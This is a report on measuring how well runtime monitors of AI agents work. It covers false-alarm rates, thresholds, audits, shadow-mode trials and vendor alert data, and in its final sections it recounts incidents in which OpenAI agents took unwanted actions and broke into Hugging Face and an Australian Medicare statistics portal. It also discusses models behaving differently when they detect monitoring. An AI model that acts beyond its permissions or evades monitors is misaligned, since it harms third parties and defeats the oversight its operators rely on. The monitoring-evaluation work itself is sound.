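Checks on the same run are seldom independent, because whatever makes one step look odd often affects the next. A monitor that wrongly flags 1% of steps in 50-step runs averages half a false flag per run, but the share of runs it flags depends on how those false flags are distributed. If they all fall in the same few runs, with every step in those runs flagged, the monitor flags only 1% of runs. If each run consists of five independent blocks of ten steps, and the monitor always judges the steps in a block alike,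 it flags 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%, of runs. At worst, no run has more than one false flag, and the monitor flags 50% of runs. The false alert rate per run therefore has to be measured on whole runs, since it can't be calculated from the rate per step alone.

Abbasi and colleagues did this for AlignmentCheck, a monitor released by Meta that asks a language model after each step whether the agent is still pursuing the user's goal. It flags a run if it flags any step. With an open model as the judge, it flagged 90.0% of the hijacked runs in one benchmark and 17.3% of the harmless ones, which gives a precision of 9.6% if 2% of runs are hijacked. If the checks were independent, a false positive rate of 1.9% per step would produce that 17.3% over a ten-step run.

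Skynet can also rescore a run after each step. These checks are far from independent, since each one includes everything the previous one scored. But the last check scores the complete run, so the false positive rate in this mode can't be lower than the 0.89% for completed runs. It could be much higher if unfinished runs look anomalous. Zhang and colleagues report the delay in this mode but not the false alarms.

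One remedy is to set the threshold using the highest score in each run. *E-valuator* (2025) records this maximum for each successful run in a calibration set and chooses a threshold that few of the maxima exceed. Because each run contributes only one number, the method works however the steps within a run depend on each other. With 1,000 calibration runs, no more than four maxima may exceed the threshold to give 95% confidence that the true false-alarm rate is at most 1%. Allowing ten, or 1% of the sample, would not give that confidence, because the sample might have fewer high scores than usual by chance.

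*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes an alert threshold whose false-alarm guarantee holds for runs of any length. After each step, the monitor calculates how much more probable the scores so far would be in a failed run than in a successful one. In a successful run, this ratio behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1, makes only fair bets, and has at most a one in twenty chance of ever reaching $20. An operator who accepts false alarms in 5% of successful runs therefore sets the threshold at 20. If every step's score is twice as probable in a failed run as in a successful one, the ratio reaches 32 after five steps and triggers an alert. The guarantee requires the true probabilities, but in practice someone has to estimate them from past successes and failures. The method can also be too cautious, and a threshold calibrated on the maximum score may catch more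 failures.

### Why the prevalence is usually unknown

The conversion depends heavily on the prevalence p, which few operators know and public records of AI failures don't supply. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the number of incidents in a database depends on how often harm occurs per use, how much people use the systems, and how many of the incidents people report. The databases record only the resulting count. Twelve reported incidents could come from 1.2 million runs with a prevalence of 0.01% if people report one incident in ten, or from 120,000 runs with a prevalence of 1% if they report one in a hundred. Skynet's precision would be about 1% in the first case and 50% in the second.

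Self-driving cars are an exception, because California requires companies testing them there to report collisions and has records of the miles driven. For deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues had to estimate usage from the popularity of software projects on the code-sharing site GitHub.

Even a reliable collision rate per mile has to be converted to a rate per window, the unit the monitor classifies. Suppose a car has one collision per 50,000 miles at an average of 30 mph. SelfOracle classifies windows of about three seconds, or 40 per mile at that speed, so only one window in two million comes right before a collision. At SelfOracle's strictest reported false positive rate, 0.2%, there would be 4,000 false alarms for every collision.

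Prevalence also depends on what the operator counts as an anomaly. The agent that Naagarajan and Streif studied failed in 90% of its runs, so a monitor for failures could have high precision even if it barely distinguished failed runs from successful ones. Successful attacks on the same agent might be thousands of times rarer.

An operator might hope to infer the prevalence from the share of runs that the detector flags. If that share is q, then q = rp + f(1 − p), and therefore

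p = (q − f) / (r − f)

If Skynet flagged 0.98% of runs, the estimated prevalence of anomalies would be 0.1%. But the estimate rises to almost 0.8% if the false positive rate, f, is 0.3%, the low end of its interval, and becomes negative if f is 2.1%. When anomalies are rare, the share of flagged runs mostly reflects the false positive rate.

A more reliable method is to have people check the runs. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends reviewing the flagged runs to estimate false alarms, reviewing a sample of the unflagged runs to estimate misses, and weighting the sample to match the mix of runs in live use. Suppose a detector flags 1,000 of 100,000 runs, and reviewers check all 1,000 and confirm 90 as anomalies. They also check 2,000 of the 99,000 unflagged runs and find one anomaly. Each sampled run represents 49.5 unflagged runs, so the estimated total is 90 + 49.5 = 139.5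 anomalies, a prevalence of about 0.14%. Without the weighting, 91 anomalies in 3,000 reviewed runs would suggest a prevalence of about 3%.

The estimate is still rough. Finding one anomaly in 2,000 runs is consistent with anything from 1 to about 280 missed anomalies, so the prevalence could be between 0.09% and 0.37%. That range rules out many of the rows an operator might otherwise have to plan for, but the review took 500 hours at ten minutes per run.

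### Choosing a threshold from the costs

The best threshold depends on what a miss costs compared with a false alarm. If a miss costs C_m and a false alarm C_f, the expected cost over N runs is

cost = N × [p(1 − r)C_m + (1 − p)f C_f]

The detector from an earlier example catches 91% of anomalies and flags 5% of normal runs at a low threshold, or catches 70% and flags 1% at a high one. The table shows results for 100,000 runs at a prevalence of 0.1%, assuming each false alarm takes ten minutes of a reviewer's time at $60 an hour, or $10. It leaves out the small cost of reviewing true alerts.

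| | No monitor | High threshold | Low threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anomalies missed | 100 | 30 | 9 |
| False alarms | 0 | 999 | 4,995 |
| Total cost if a miss costs $500 | $50,000 | $24,990 | $54,450 |
| Total cost if a miss costs $10,000 | $1,000,000 | $309,990 | $139,950 |

If a miss costs $500, the low threshold is worse than having no monitor at all. If a miss costs $10,000, it is clearly the best choice. The low threshold catches 21 more anomalies than the high one and raises 3,996 more false alarms, about 190 for each extra catch. It is therefore the cheaper setting whenever a miss costs more than about $1,900. In general, lowering the threshold pays as long as

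(increase in r) / (increase in f) > (1 − p)C_f / (p C_m)

An operator can use this comparison to choose a threshold even when the prevalence is uncertain. The break-even cost of a miss falls from $1,900 at a prevalence of 0.1% to about $190 at 1%. An operator who knows only that the prevalence is in that range should choose the low threshold if a miss costs $10,000 and the high one if it costs $50. The operator needs a better estimate of the prevalence only if a miss costs between $190 and $1,900.

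The cost of a false alarm depends on what happens after an alert. If the monitor cancels the run automatically and a cancelled order costs the company $200, the break-even point at a prevalence of 0.1% rises to about $38,000. The operator could use a high threshold for automatic cancellation and a lower one for sending runs to a reviewer.

### When low precision is acceptable

Reviewing an alert is worthwhile if the review costs less than the precision multiplied by the loss prevented by catching an anomaly. Trajectory Guard's precision is only 0.2% at the lowest prevalence, but at $10 per review, checking its alerts would still pay for itself if each anomaly caught saved more than about $5,500, as preventing a $10,000 refund would.

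This calculation assumes that people examine the 5,000th alert as carefully as the first, which Axelsson doubted. He found no experiments on intrusion detection, but studies of operators in power stations and paper mills suggested that most stop trusting an alarm long before half of its alerts are false. If reviewers mistakenly dismiss half of the true alerts, the combined recall of the detector and reviewers falls from 91% to 45.5%.

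The alert also has to come in time for the review to prevent the loss. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, count a detection only if the monitor's first flag comes between the agent's first commitment to something harmful and the completion of the harmful goal. In their prompt-injection attacks, the median window was two messages long. Their best monitors had an AUC of 0.95 on attacks that split a harmful request into innocuous parts, but all of them were poor at placing the first flag inside the window. An operator who wants to prevent harm should count late alerts as misses when calculating r.

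Many teams will run out of reviewer time before they reach the economic optimum. Pramod and colleagues therefore compare monitors by their recall when each may flag a fixed share of harmless runs. They avoid F1 because it changes with prevalence. Their 10% limit is suitable for comparing monitors but would be generous in live use, since 100,000 mostly normal runs could produce nearly 10,000 false alarms, which would take about 1,650 hours to review. A team with 100 hours can read 600 alerts, so it needs a false positive rate below 0.6%. It can also skip the fixed threshold and read the 600 highest-scoring runs, which fits Naagarajan and Streif's advice to use a monitor for ranking runs when failures are rare.

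A middle course is to wait for more evidence before taking costly action. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses waiting-time policies, on the grounds that acting on every signal is expensive and ignoring signals makes the detector useless. An alert multiplies the odds of an anomaly by r/f, which is about 100 for Skynet. If one user in 10,000 is an attacker, one alert raises the probability to about 1%, and a second, independent alert raises it to about 50%. But repeated alerts are not always independent, since a stock auditor whose work always looks unusual would trigger both. Waiting may also let an attack succeed, because an attacker may need only one session.

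False alarms matter less when responding to them does little harm and anomalies are common. *Learn then Bet* (2026) presents a monitor that stops a coding agent's run when it seems likely to fail. In a test on real programming problems, the monitor had a false positive rate of 13.64%, far above Skynet's. It saved 34.46% of the tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes), and the share of correct outputs rose from 18.33% to 21.59%. These percentages fit a test of 120 runs in which the monitor stopped 3 of 22 successful runs and 29 of 98 failing ones. About 91% of its alerts would then have been correct, because most runs were failures. The agent would have solved three fewer problems but about 32% more per token, which would suit an operator with a long queue of problems but not somebody who needs a particular problem solved.

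## Tests needed before a monitor is relied on in live operation

To forecast alerts and misses, an operator can measure recall and the false positive rate on its own agent instead of relying on published scores, which were measured on other systems. The tests start with a written claim and recorded traffic, and end with giving the monitor permission to stop a run. The early tests take few resources, so a monitor that fails one need not go on to the later tests, which take more.

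### A written claim

The operator first writes down what the monitor has to achieve. For the shop agent that a customer asked for a $10,000 refund, the claim might read:

- Hazard: the agent approves a refund larger than the customer paid.
- Unit: one customer session.
- Tolerated misses: at most 5% of sessions with such a refund.
- Alert budget: at most 100 false alarms per 100,000 sessions.
- Time to alert: two minutes after the approval, because the bank releases the money after ten.

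A claim like this makes it possible for the detector to fail a test, though it doesn't yet show how good the detector is. Ferreira and colleagues describe how safety engineers arrive at such claims by starting from a hazard analysis of the whole machine, then turning each objective into a condition that the monitor can observe.

A monitor that reads agents' output can't detect failures that leave no text. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026) describes a monitor for language-model agents that write digests and analyses for their user. The monitor looks for internal errors that an agent has turned into fluent but false text, such as an error page that became an analysis of a "platform crisis". Wu labelled 24 past incidents by whether a monitor that reads the agents' output could have noticed them. Three were fully detectable and five partly. The other 16, such as a process that died silently,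 left no text to read. A claim to detect "silent failures" would therefore have been false for two thirds of the incidents, however well the detector worked.

### A frozen detector

Next, the operator freezes everything that affects an alert, including the threshold, the prompts, the version of any judge model and the software that collects the logs. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) studies the closely related problem of showing that a document filter has missed little of what it should have found. Its guarantees hold only if the filter is frozen before anyone looks at the test labels. If a team improves its detector after seeing a miss, that miss becomes training material, and the new version needs fresh test data.

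An update that improves a detector overall can also make it miss events it used to catch. *STRAL* (2026) tested detectors that adapt to new data while they screen security events. Adaptation increased recall in all five samples, but each time the adapted detector missed some events that the frozen one had detected, and it raised more false alarms. A stricter scheme checked every proposed update on the full stream of 8.45 million events. It accepted one of 511 updates and gained 1,935 detections without losing any, but it needed 25,550 labels.

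The operator should also fix the pass mark in advance, because the people who judge the monitor often built it. Wu set three conditions for promoting the monitor before reading its trial results: no unfixed false alarm that kept recurring, at least one confirmed detection or a period without alerts, and almost no cost on quiet days. Setting conditions in advance is good practice, but a monitor that never raises an alert would meet all three of these. Wu had other evidence that the rules worked, but an operator who copies the conditions should add one that such a monitor would fail.

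### Replay on recorded traffic

The frozen detector then scores recorded live runs that nobody used to build it. This mainly measures the false positive rate f. If each normal run has a chance f of triggering an alert, the chance of no false alarm in n independent runs is (1 − f)ⁿ. To support the claim that f is below 0.1% with 95% confidence, the test has to be long enough that a detector with f = 0.1% would pass it at most 5% of the time:

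0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 = 2,995

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the same figure for tests that look for harmful outputs. A shorter test is easy to pass by luck. For example, a detector with f = 0.1% would raise no false alarms in 520 normal runs 59% of the time.

The same formula works for recall, with misses in place of false alarms. A detector that catches only 95% of faults has a 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%, chance of catching 59 out of 59. With 58 faults the chance is 5.1%, so 59 is the smallest number of faults that, if all are caught, supports recall above 95% with 95% confidence. At 90% confidence, 45 faults are enough, and *CORE-RL* (2026) gives the same number for testing whether a trained control program fails less than 5% of the time.

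If the detector makes mistakes, the test has to be longer.

| Mistakes allowed | Normal runs needed to support f below 0.1% | Faults needed to support recall above 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 59 |
| 1 | about 4,740 | 93 |
| 2 | about 6,290 | 124 |

The operator has to choose a row before the test. A detector whose true rate is 0.05%, half the limit, would still fail the test in the first row 78% of the time, so the operator will be strongly tempted to test it again. But if a detector with a true rate of 0.1% is tested ten times, on fresh runs each time, it has a 40% chance of passing at least once.

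The numbers also assume that runs are independent. Kaur uses a standard correction for runs that come in groups:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the size of a group and ρ is the correlation within it. If 3,000 runs come from 300 customers with ten runs each, and ρ is 0.1, the runs carry about as much information as 1,580 independent runs and would support a limit of about 0.19% instead of 0.1%. Kaur calls this a rough approximation. Taking one run per customer avoids the correlation within groups.

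The other assumption is that the recorded runs resemble future ones. As Kaur points out, a clean result on one kind of traffic puts no limit on the false-alarm rate for another. Recorded runs often contain too few sessions from rare groups of users. If stock auditors make up 2% of sessions, a replay of 3,000 sessions contains about 60 of theirs, and seeing no false alarms in those 60 supports only the claim that the false-alarm rate for auditors is below about 5%. *ProxyGuard* (2026) calculates that finding 500 cases from a group of that size requires screening roughly 25,000 records.

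Replay can't show much about recall, because few recorded runs are anomalous and people may not have noticed the ones that are. A flagged run could be one of these, so someone should read every flagged run before counting it as a false alarm. Replay also leaves out what happens after an alert. Ferreira and colleagues cite a study of driving software in which tests on stored data missed safety violations that appeared once the software was controlling a simulated car.

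### Withheld types of fault

To measure recall on unfamiliar faults, the developers set aside whole types of fault and never use them to write rules, train the detector or set thresholds. Withholding single examples isn't enough, because the developers will have used others of the same type to build the detector.

The first layer of the monitor in Wu's study consists of five fixed rules, each based on a past incident. These rules caught all six known faults but none of four faults for which nobody had written a rule, including an invented conference acceptance that contained no suspicious wording. The second layer, a language-model judge, normally reads only what the rules have flagged, so it could not have caught these four faults either. Wu calls the monitor a "regression engine", meaning that it checks whether known faults have returned.

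These samples are very small. Catching six out of six faults would only support a claim of recall above 61%, even if the faults were a random sample, and catching none of four new faults is compatible with recall of up to 53% on such faults. The result is still a strong warning, because we would expect it from rules that match particular phrases.

A test with many faults may also cover only a few types. Suppose a detector catches 590 faults, 59 from each of ten withheld types. This is good evidence about those ten types, but it is a sample of only ten for estimating the share of all types the detector would catch, and it supports only a share above 74%. Even that requires the ten to be a random sample of the types that will occur, and nobody has a list of those types to draw from.

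### Faults planted in the running system

A team that did not build the detector then causes faults in the real system. It might give the shop agent a forged receipt, or plant an instruction to upload a fake credential to a server the team controls. The developers shouldn't know when the faults will occur or what they will be. These faults go through the real tools, permissions and logging software, unlike faults edited into a log.

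The team has to confirm that each planted fault took effect. In the security test by Bühler and colleagues, the agent never carried out seven of the attacks, so a detector of harmful actions had nothing to find in those runs. Boston and colleagues injected errors that were real but left no trace in the agent's logs. Leaving those errors out of the count would overstate recall, because the operator still faces the hazard. The claim should therefore define in advance which planted faults count.

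The team should also plant harmless changes of similar size, such as a genuine but unusual receipt, to check that the detector isn't just reacting to the team's presence. Another useful check is what Wu calls sabotage. For each of the six known faults, Wu switched off the one rule that was supposed to catch it and confirmed that the fault then got through. Wu took this precaution because 67 of the same system's checks had once run empty commands for months.

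If the team plants 59 different faults and the detector catches them all, the result supports recall above 95% on faults the team would plant. Catching the same fault 59 times would not support that claim. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) makes the same point about AI developers' published safety results, some of which count repeated attempts at a single task, even though those attempts can't be treated as independent trials.

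Planted faults can also be easier to find than natural ones. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) used artificial agents to test a tool that finds unauthorised agents on company computers. The tool scanned the artificial agents seconds after they started, while most of their traces were still fresh. The paper describes this as the best case for a periodic scan.

A more basic limit is that a capable system may behave differently when it can detect testing or monitoring. If so, planted faults show how well the monitor catches behaviour that resembles them, but they set no limit on how often it misses behaviour that appears only when the system detects no observation. Planting more faults of the same kind would not help. Making the tests hard to distinguish from ordinary work reduces the problem, but the operator can't easily verify that the problem is gone. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) similarly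 warns that statistical certificates for agents depend on assumptions about how test results carry over to use, and that the tests do not check those assumptions.

### Shadow mode

In shadow mode the detector scores live runs as they happen, but its alerts trigger no action. This tests the detector on current traffic, with real delays and gaps in the logs. *Detecting Shadow AI* recommends a silent trial of a few weeks for its own tool, because tests with artificial agents can't measure how common real agents are or how often the tool would be wrong on a real population.

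*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of safety methods, uses the same term for a different test, in which the agent works on real inputs but can't write to outside systems or do anything irreversible. This is safer, but it changes the data the monitor receives, because a refund that never goes through doesn't produce the usual confirmation. An operator could run both tests, first blocking the agent's side effects and then letting it act while the monitor raises no alerts. Existing safeguards, such as a fixed refund limit, have to stay in place during the second test because the monitor provides no protection.

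Wu's trial shows that shadow mode is good at exposing recurring false alarms. On the first live run, a rule against repetitive filler text fired on a star-rating field that about ten sources used legitimately. It would have raised the same false alarm every day. Wu fixed the problem that day, and the monitor then ran for 26 days without an alert.

A quiet period is weak evidence that a monitor is ready for live use. If days are independent, 26 days without a false alarm are compatible with false alarms on up to 11% of days. They are also compatible with a monitor that has stopped working. Wu promoted the monitor to live use, and it raised no alert in the next 12 recorded days either, so Wu reported its live precision as "undefined". This is much better than claiming 100%, but the monitor's value in live use remains unproven. Planting a few faults during the quiet period would have shown whether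 the monitor was still working.

The length of the trial should depend on more than the number of runs. A company with 18,000 runs a day would reach 2,995 runs in about four hours, but it would learn nothing about how the monitor performs at weekends, during month-end accounts or on the night shift.

### Auditing the runs that raised no alert

Recall on real anomalies is the hardest figure to obtain because it depends on how many anomalies the detector missed, so someone has to read unflagged runs. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that reviewing alerts alone isn't enough. Two systems could produce identical alerts even if every unflagged run is normal in one and anomalous in the other. Reviewers who read only the alerts would assign the same labels in both cases, so those labels can't distinguish a detector that misses nothing from one that is nearly useless.

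A simple random sample of the runs gives an unbiased estimate, but *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) notes that the estimate varies a lot when errors are rare. A stratified audit divides the runs into groups and samples more heavily where misses seem likely, usually just below the alert threshold. Suppose the detector flags 1,000 of 100,000 shadow-mode runs, and reviewers audit the groups as follows.

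| Group | Runs | Audited | Anomalies found | Runs that each audited run represents | Estimated anomalies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 1,000 | 90 | 1 | 90 |
| Just below the threshold | 2,000 | 500 | 5 | 4 | 20 |
| All others | 97,000 | 2,000 | 0 | 48.5 | 0 |

The estimated recall is 90/(90 + 20 + 0), or 82%. A simple random sample of 2,500 unflagged runs would have included only about 50 from the middle group, and probably none of its 20 anomalies.

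However, the zero in the last row doesn't mean that the 97,000 runs contain no anomalies. By the formula used for false alarms, finding none in 2,000 is compatible at 95% confidence with a rate of up to

1 − 0.05^(1/2,000) = 0.15%

In 97,000 runs, that is about 145 missed anomalies. Recall could then be as low as 90/(90 + 20 + 145), or 35%.

This calculation still treats the estimate of 20 anomalies in the middle group as exact. To cover both groups with 95% confidence overall, the operator can allow a 2.5% chance of error in each. Finding five anomalies in 500 runs is then compatible with a rate of up to 2.3%, or 46 anomalies in the middle group. The upper limit for the last group rises to about 179. The lower limit on recall falls to 90/(90 + 46 + 179), or 29%.

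Most of the uncertainty comes from the largest group, where even a tiny miss rate adds up to many misses. *SemReuse* (2026), which applies the same formula to database search results, notes that the sample needed to limit a rate doesn't depend on the group's size. But the number of misses is the rate multiplied by the size, so limiting it to a given number takes a larger sample in a larger group. If we still assume 20 misses in the middle group, raising the lower limit from 35% to 50% would take an audit of about 4,000 runs from the largest group that finds no misses. Raising it to 80% would take about 61,000 runs, or more than 10,000 hours at ten minutes per run.

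Without further assumptions, an auditor can't avoid this much reading by choosing runs more cleverly. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that to rule out m or more misses among N unflagged runs, an auditor must read a number of runs roughly proportional to N/m, even when choosing each run based on the results so far. The operator could assume that anomalies become rarer as the anomaly score falls, which is plausible for obvious faults but doubtful for an attacker who tries to look ordinary.

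Repeating the audit over time helps more. If ten periods give the same results, the detector has caught 900 anomalies and reviewers have found none in 20,000 audited runs from the last group. The upper limit on misses in that group is still about 145, but now out of 970,000 runs. With an estimated 200 misses in the middle group, the first calculation gives a lower limit of 900/(900 + 200 + 145), or 72%. Pooling the periods is valid only while the detector and the traffic stay the same.

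### Labels that can be trusted

These figures all assume that reviewers label every run correctly. If the reviewers overlooked just one anomaly among the 2,000 runs in the last group, it would count as 48.5 misses, and estimated recall would drop from 82% to 57%.

Two people should label each run separately, without seeing the detector's score, the group the run came from or each other's answer. The group should be hidden because it can reveal that a run scored low, which would lead a reviewer to expect the run to be normal. *Governance by Evidence* (2025) used similar blinding in an audit of 1,000 research papers that software had classified. The human reviewer saw the source text but not the software's labels or reasons.

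Overall agreement between reviewers is a poor measure of label quality when anomalies are rare. Suppose each of two reviewers marks five of the 500 runs just below the threshold as anomalous, but only three are the same. They agree on 99.2% of the runs, but on only three of the seven that either of them marked. Counting only those three as anomalies gives 12 estimated misses and a recall of 88%, while counting all seven gives 28 misses and a recall of 76%. A third reviewer can settle the four disputed runs, but the operator should also report the range, since boundary cases may have no right answer. Dropping the disputed runs from the calculation would hide this uncertainty. Wu's plan leaves inconclusive alerts out of the precision figure and relies on a single reviewer, which would have been a weakness if there had been any alerts.

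Confirmed outcomes, such as a reversed payment, the use of a stolen key or a complaint that proves justified, make better labels than a reviewer's impression of a log. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) recommends matching each problem that users report to the record of the run that caused it. If the detector didn't flag that run, the operator has found a miss without an audit. But outcomes arrive late and cover only harm that somebody noticed, so they can't show the total number of misses.

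### From alert to response

A detector prevents harm only if a person or program acts on its alert in time. If it catches 90% of harmful refunds but the shop stops only 80% of those before the bank pays, the system prevents 72%. The operator has to measure this prevention rate across the whole chain, from the agent's action to the moment the agent has stopped.

A drill might plant a refund that the bank will release after ten minutes. The log arrives after 20 seconds, the detector takes one second, and the alert appears on a reviewer's screen 30 seconds later. The reviewer opens it after six minutes and presses a button that takes ten seconds to work, so the shop stops the refund with about three minutes to spare. At night, when the reviewer takes 25 minutes, the refund goes through, even though the detector's recall is the same. The operator should therefore run unannounced drills at all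 hours and count late responses as misses instead of averaging the times. To support the claim that more than 95% of responses come in time, 59 varied drills would all have to succeed.

Wu's log of the monitor's own faults shows how a monitor can fail unnoticed. The program that started the monitor never loaded the file containing the setting that switched it from shadow mode to active use, so changing the setting would have done nothing. Wu found this by checking the switch before relying on it. On the day of the change, the monitor added its findings only after the system had prepared the material for its daily quality score, so the findings could not affect the score, although the monitor's reports stated that they did. In a third fault, if the monitor failed to write its daily report, it would send nothing and record that all was well. None of the ten faults in the log came to light through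 the monitor's ordinary operation. They were found through code reviews, checks before the switch and sceptical reading of its reports.

An automatic stop needs its own test, because stopping an agent partway through a task may also cause harm. The agent might have cancelled a customer's old order but not yet placed the new one, or started a script that keeps running after the agent stops. For vehicles, Ferreira and colleagues describe running the same scenarios with and without the monitor and comparing the results on safety gain, residual hazard and availability loss. Suppose 60 of 100 planted faults cause a loss without the monitor and 12 do with it, so the monitor prevents 48 losses. If it also interrupts 10 of 1,000 normal runs, the operator can weigh those interruptions against the prevented losses, a comparison that neither recall nor F1 provides.

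### Permission to alert, pause and block

A monitor doesn't need the same evidence for every power. The table suggests what an operator might require before each extension.

| Permission | Cost of a false alarm | Evidence to require first |
|---|---|---|
| Alert a person | A reviewer's time | Replay and shadow mode stay within the alert budget, and planted faults reach the reviewer |
| Pause a run until a person decides | A delay for a legitimate user | Drills show that people decide in time, day and night, and that paused runs resume correctly |
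| Block an action or cancel a run | Legitimate work fails | A much lower false positive rate, and tests showing that the stop leaves everything in a safe state |

The last row can require many test runs. If the operator accepts at most 10 wrongly cancelled runs in 100,000, the limit on f is 0.01%, and supporting it takes about 30,000 normal runs without a false alarm. Setting a higher threshold for blocking than for alerting makes the limit easier to meet but lowers recall, so the operator has to repeat the recall tests at that threshold. The choice of response can also depend on the severity of the failure. Boston and colleagues reserve an immediate halt for failures that compromise the whole process, and require human review when a result may be materially wrong.

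Each extension of a monitor's powers should be easy to reverse. Wu could return the monitor to shadow mode by changing one setting, and argues that this justifies promoting a monitor whose value is still unproven. The argument is sound for alerts to a person, which is roughly what Wu's monitor was promoted to do, but weak for blocking, because returning to shadow mode doesn't restore a cancelled order. Marín and Chaudhary propose automatic controls that may tighten restrictions on an agent but never relax them. This stops an attacker from manipulating the system into loosening restrictions, but every tightening changes the threshold, so an operator could no longer rely on the previously measured false positive rate.

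### How this compares with published guidance

Recent guidance supports most of these steps. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* recommends testing with attacks by both automated tools and people before shadow mode, then turning shadow-mode records into later tests. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* calls for automatic alerts on unusual runs and for experts in the field to read sampled runs regularly. Ferreira and colleagues want the tests to be based on a hazard analysis and to measure the effect on the whole system.

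The procedure above is stricter than simply reading sampled runs, mainly in its numerical requirements. Reading sampled runs will reveal problems, but it yields an estimate of recall only if the sample is random within each group, the operator weights it correctly and the unflagged runs are included. Kaur similarly asks that published safety tests include exact counts, the unit they refer to and an upper limit on the error rate. In nine public documents from leading AI developers, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials.

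The main objection to the stricter version is the reviewing time it requires. The stratified audit took 3,500 reviews, or about 580 hours, to establish that recall was above 29%. A small team with a monitor that only sends alerts could reasonably skip that audit, plant a few dozen varied faults instead, and state that recall on real anomalies is unknown. An operator who wants to remove a human check because the monitor is in place could not reasonably skip it, since missed anomalies would then reach customers without anyone else checking for them.

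## What monitors in operation have shown, and how the evidence is kept current

Companies that monitor live agents have published counts of alerts, but hardly any have published audits of the runs that triggered no alerts. These counts are therefore a better guide to how much work a monitor creates than to how many problems it finds.

### Alert counts from two vendors

In June 2026 Codenotary announced that its monitor, AgentMon, was checking more than 3 million agent interactions a day for customers, and that about 7% of them, or roughly 210,000, triggered a detection. Some detections concern exposed passwords or attempts to act outside approved limits, while others concern repeated retries or heavy token use, which waste money but may do no other harm. In the announcement, Codenotary calls the flagged interactions "potentially unsafe or non-compliant", but it doesn't say how many anyone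 checked, how many proved to be real problems or how many problems AgentMon missed, so nobody can calculate precision or recall from it. Reviewing one day's alerts at ten minutes each would take 35,000 hours, so people probably read only a small fraction of them.

Intezer's software sorts alerts for corporate security teams. Its report *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (Fishbein, 2026) reviews about 16.9 million alerts, of which about 73,000 came from the use of AI tools. Of those 73,000, Intezer classed 94.1% as noise, meaning legitimate activity, and 5.8% as security risks, such as an agent running with its permission prompts switched off. About 15 alerts, or 0.02%, were real attacks. These were mainly fraudulent emails that used the names of AI companies as bait, and no organisation's own agent carried out any of them.

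So the precision of these alerts is about 6% if risks count as true alerts, 0.02% if only attacks count, and zero if only attacks by a company's own agents count. Unlike Codenotary, Intezer investigated the alerts, but Fishbein doesn't say whether people or software made the final classification, or how often two reviewers agreed.

Most of the false alarms came from rules that security companies wrote before agents existed, so the 94.1% is also not the false-alarm share of a monitor built for agents. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* describes the same problem in its customers' data, where coding agents trigger rules meant for human intruders.

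In live use, Intezer's software closed 81.7% of the AI-related alerts automatically, sent 5.4% to an analyst and marked the rest for follow-up. Since 94.1% of the alerts were noise, at least 12.4% were noise that the software left open, which is at least two thirds of those it left open. A buyer would learn more from how many of the about 4,200 risk alerts the software closed without an analyst seeing them, but Fishbein doesn't report that number.

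Fishbein also acknowledges that staff pasting company documents into AI services rarely sets off the detection software on their computers, so the study probably undercounts this kind of exposure. The results also depend heavily on a few sources. One rule at one customer produced 55% of the critical alerts, because a coding agent doing ordinary setup work kept triggering it.

### A developer's account of its own monitor

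OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor for a model that works alone for hours or days. During limited internal use, the model took unwanted actions that OpenAI's existing tests had not covered, and OpenAI paused access. It then added the monitor, which reads the whole trajectory and can pause a session to ask the user whether the model should continue.

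OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying "a small set" of the environments in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that they caught considerably more of the unwanted actions and that the ones they missed were all of low severity. It doesn't report the number of environments, alerts, confirmed cases or misses, or the false positive rate on harmless sessions. The model didn't always repeat its earlier behaviour, so some replays may have contained nothing to catch. OpenAI had also designed the safeguards in response to these failures, so the test is weak evidence of how well they would catch new failures.

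The severity labels are debatable too. One missed action was a command that would have ended every process the model had permission to stop, but it did no damage because it timed out. A reviewer who labels actions by their outcome would call this minor, but one who goes by what the model attempted might not.

A lack of detected incidents is evidence only about the runs that were monitored. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI wrote that it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards since it restored access several weeks earlier. The same day, its investigators found evidence that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Both findings can be true because the attack came from cybersecurity evaluations that ran without OpenAI's usual safeguards. OpenAI later explained in a technical report that it had focused its monitoring of models' written reasoning on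 internal coding work, with less attention to research workloads.

### What raised the alarm in two incidents

The attack on Hugging Face and an earlier intrusion into an Australian government website show how long detection can take. In the earlier intrusion, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending in an internal test gained access to non-public files on a portal for statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

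| | Hugging Face | Medicare statistics portal |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access | 11 to 13 July | 19 June in Australia (18 June in the United States) |
| OpenAI identified its agents' role | 20 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI told the organisation | 20 July | 10 September |
| How the organisation first learned of the intrusion | Its own detection, before 16 July | OpenAI's email |

Hugging Face found the intrusion itself. Scientific American reports that the company said its own AI played an integral part in detecting and investigating the attack. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which cites the Wall Street Journal, the company ended the attack two days after detecting it.

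On 19 July, OpenAI's security monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems, which had played no part in the break-in at Hugging Face. No detector at OpenAI had identified that attack. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials after the attack. The two companies made the connection by comparing evidence.

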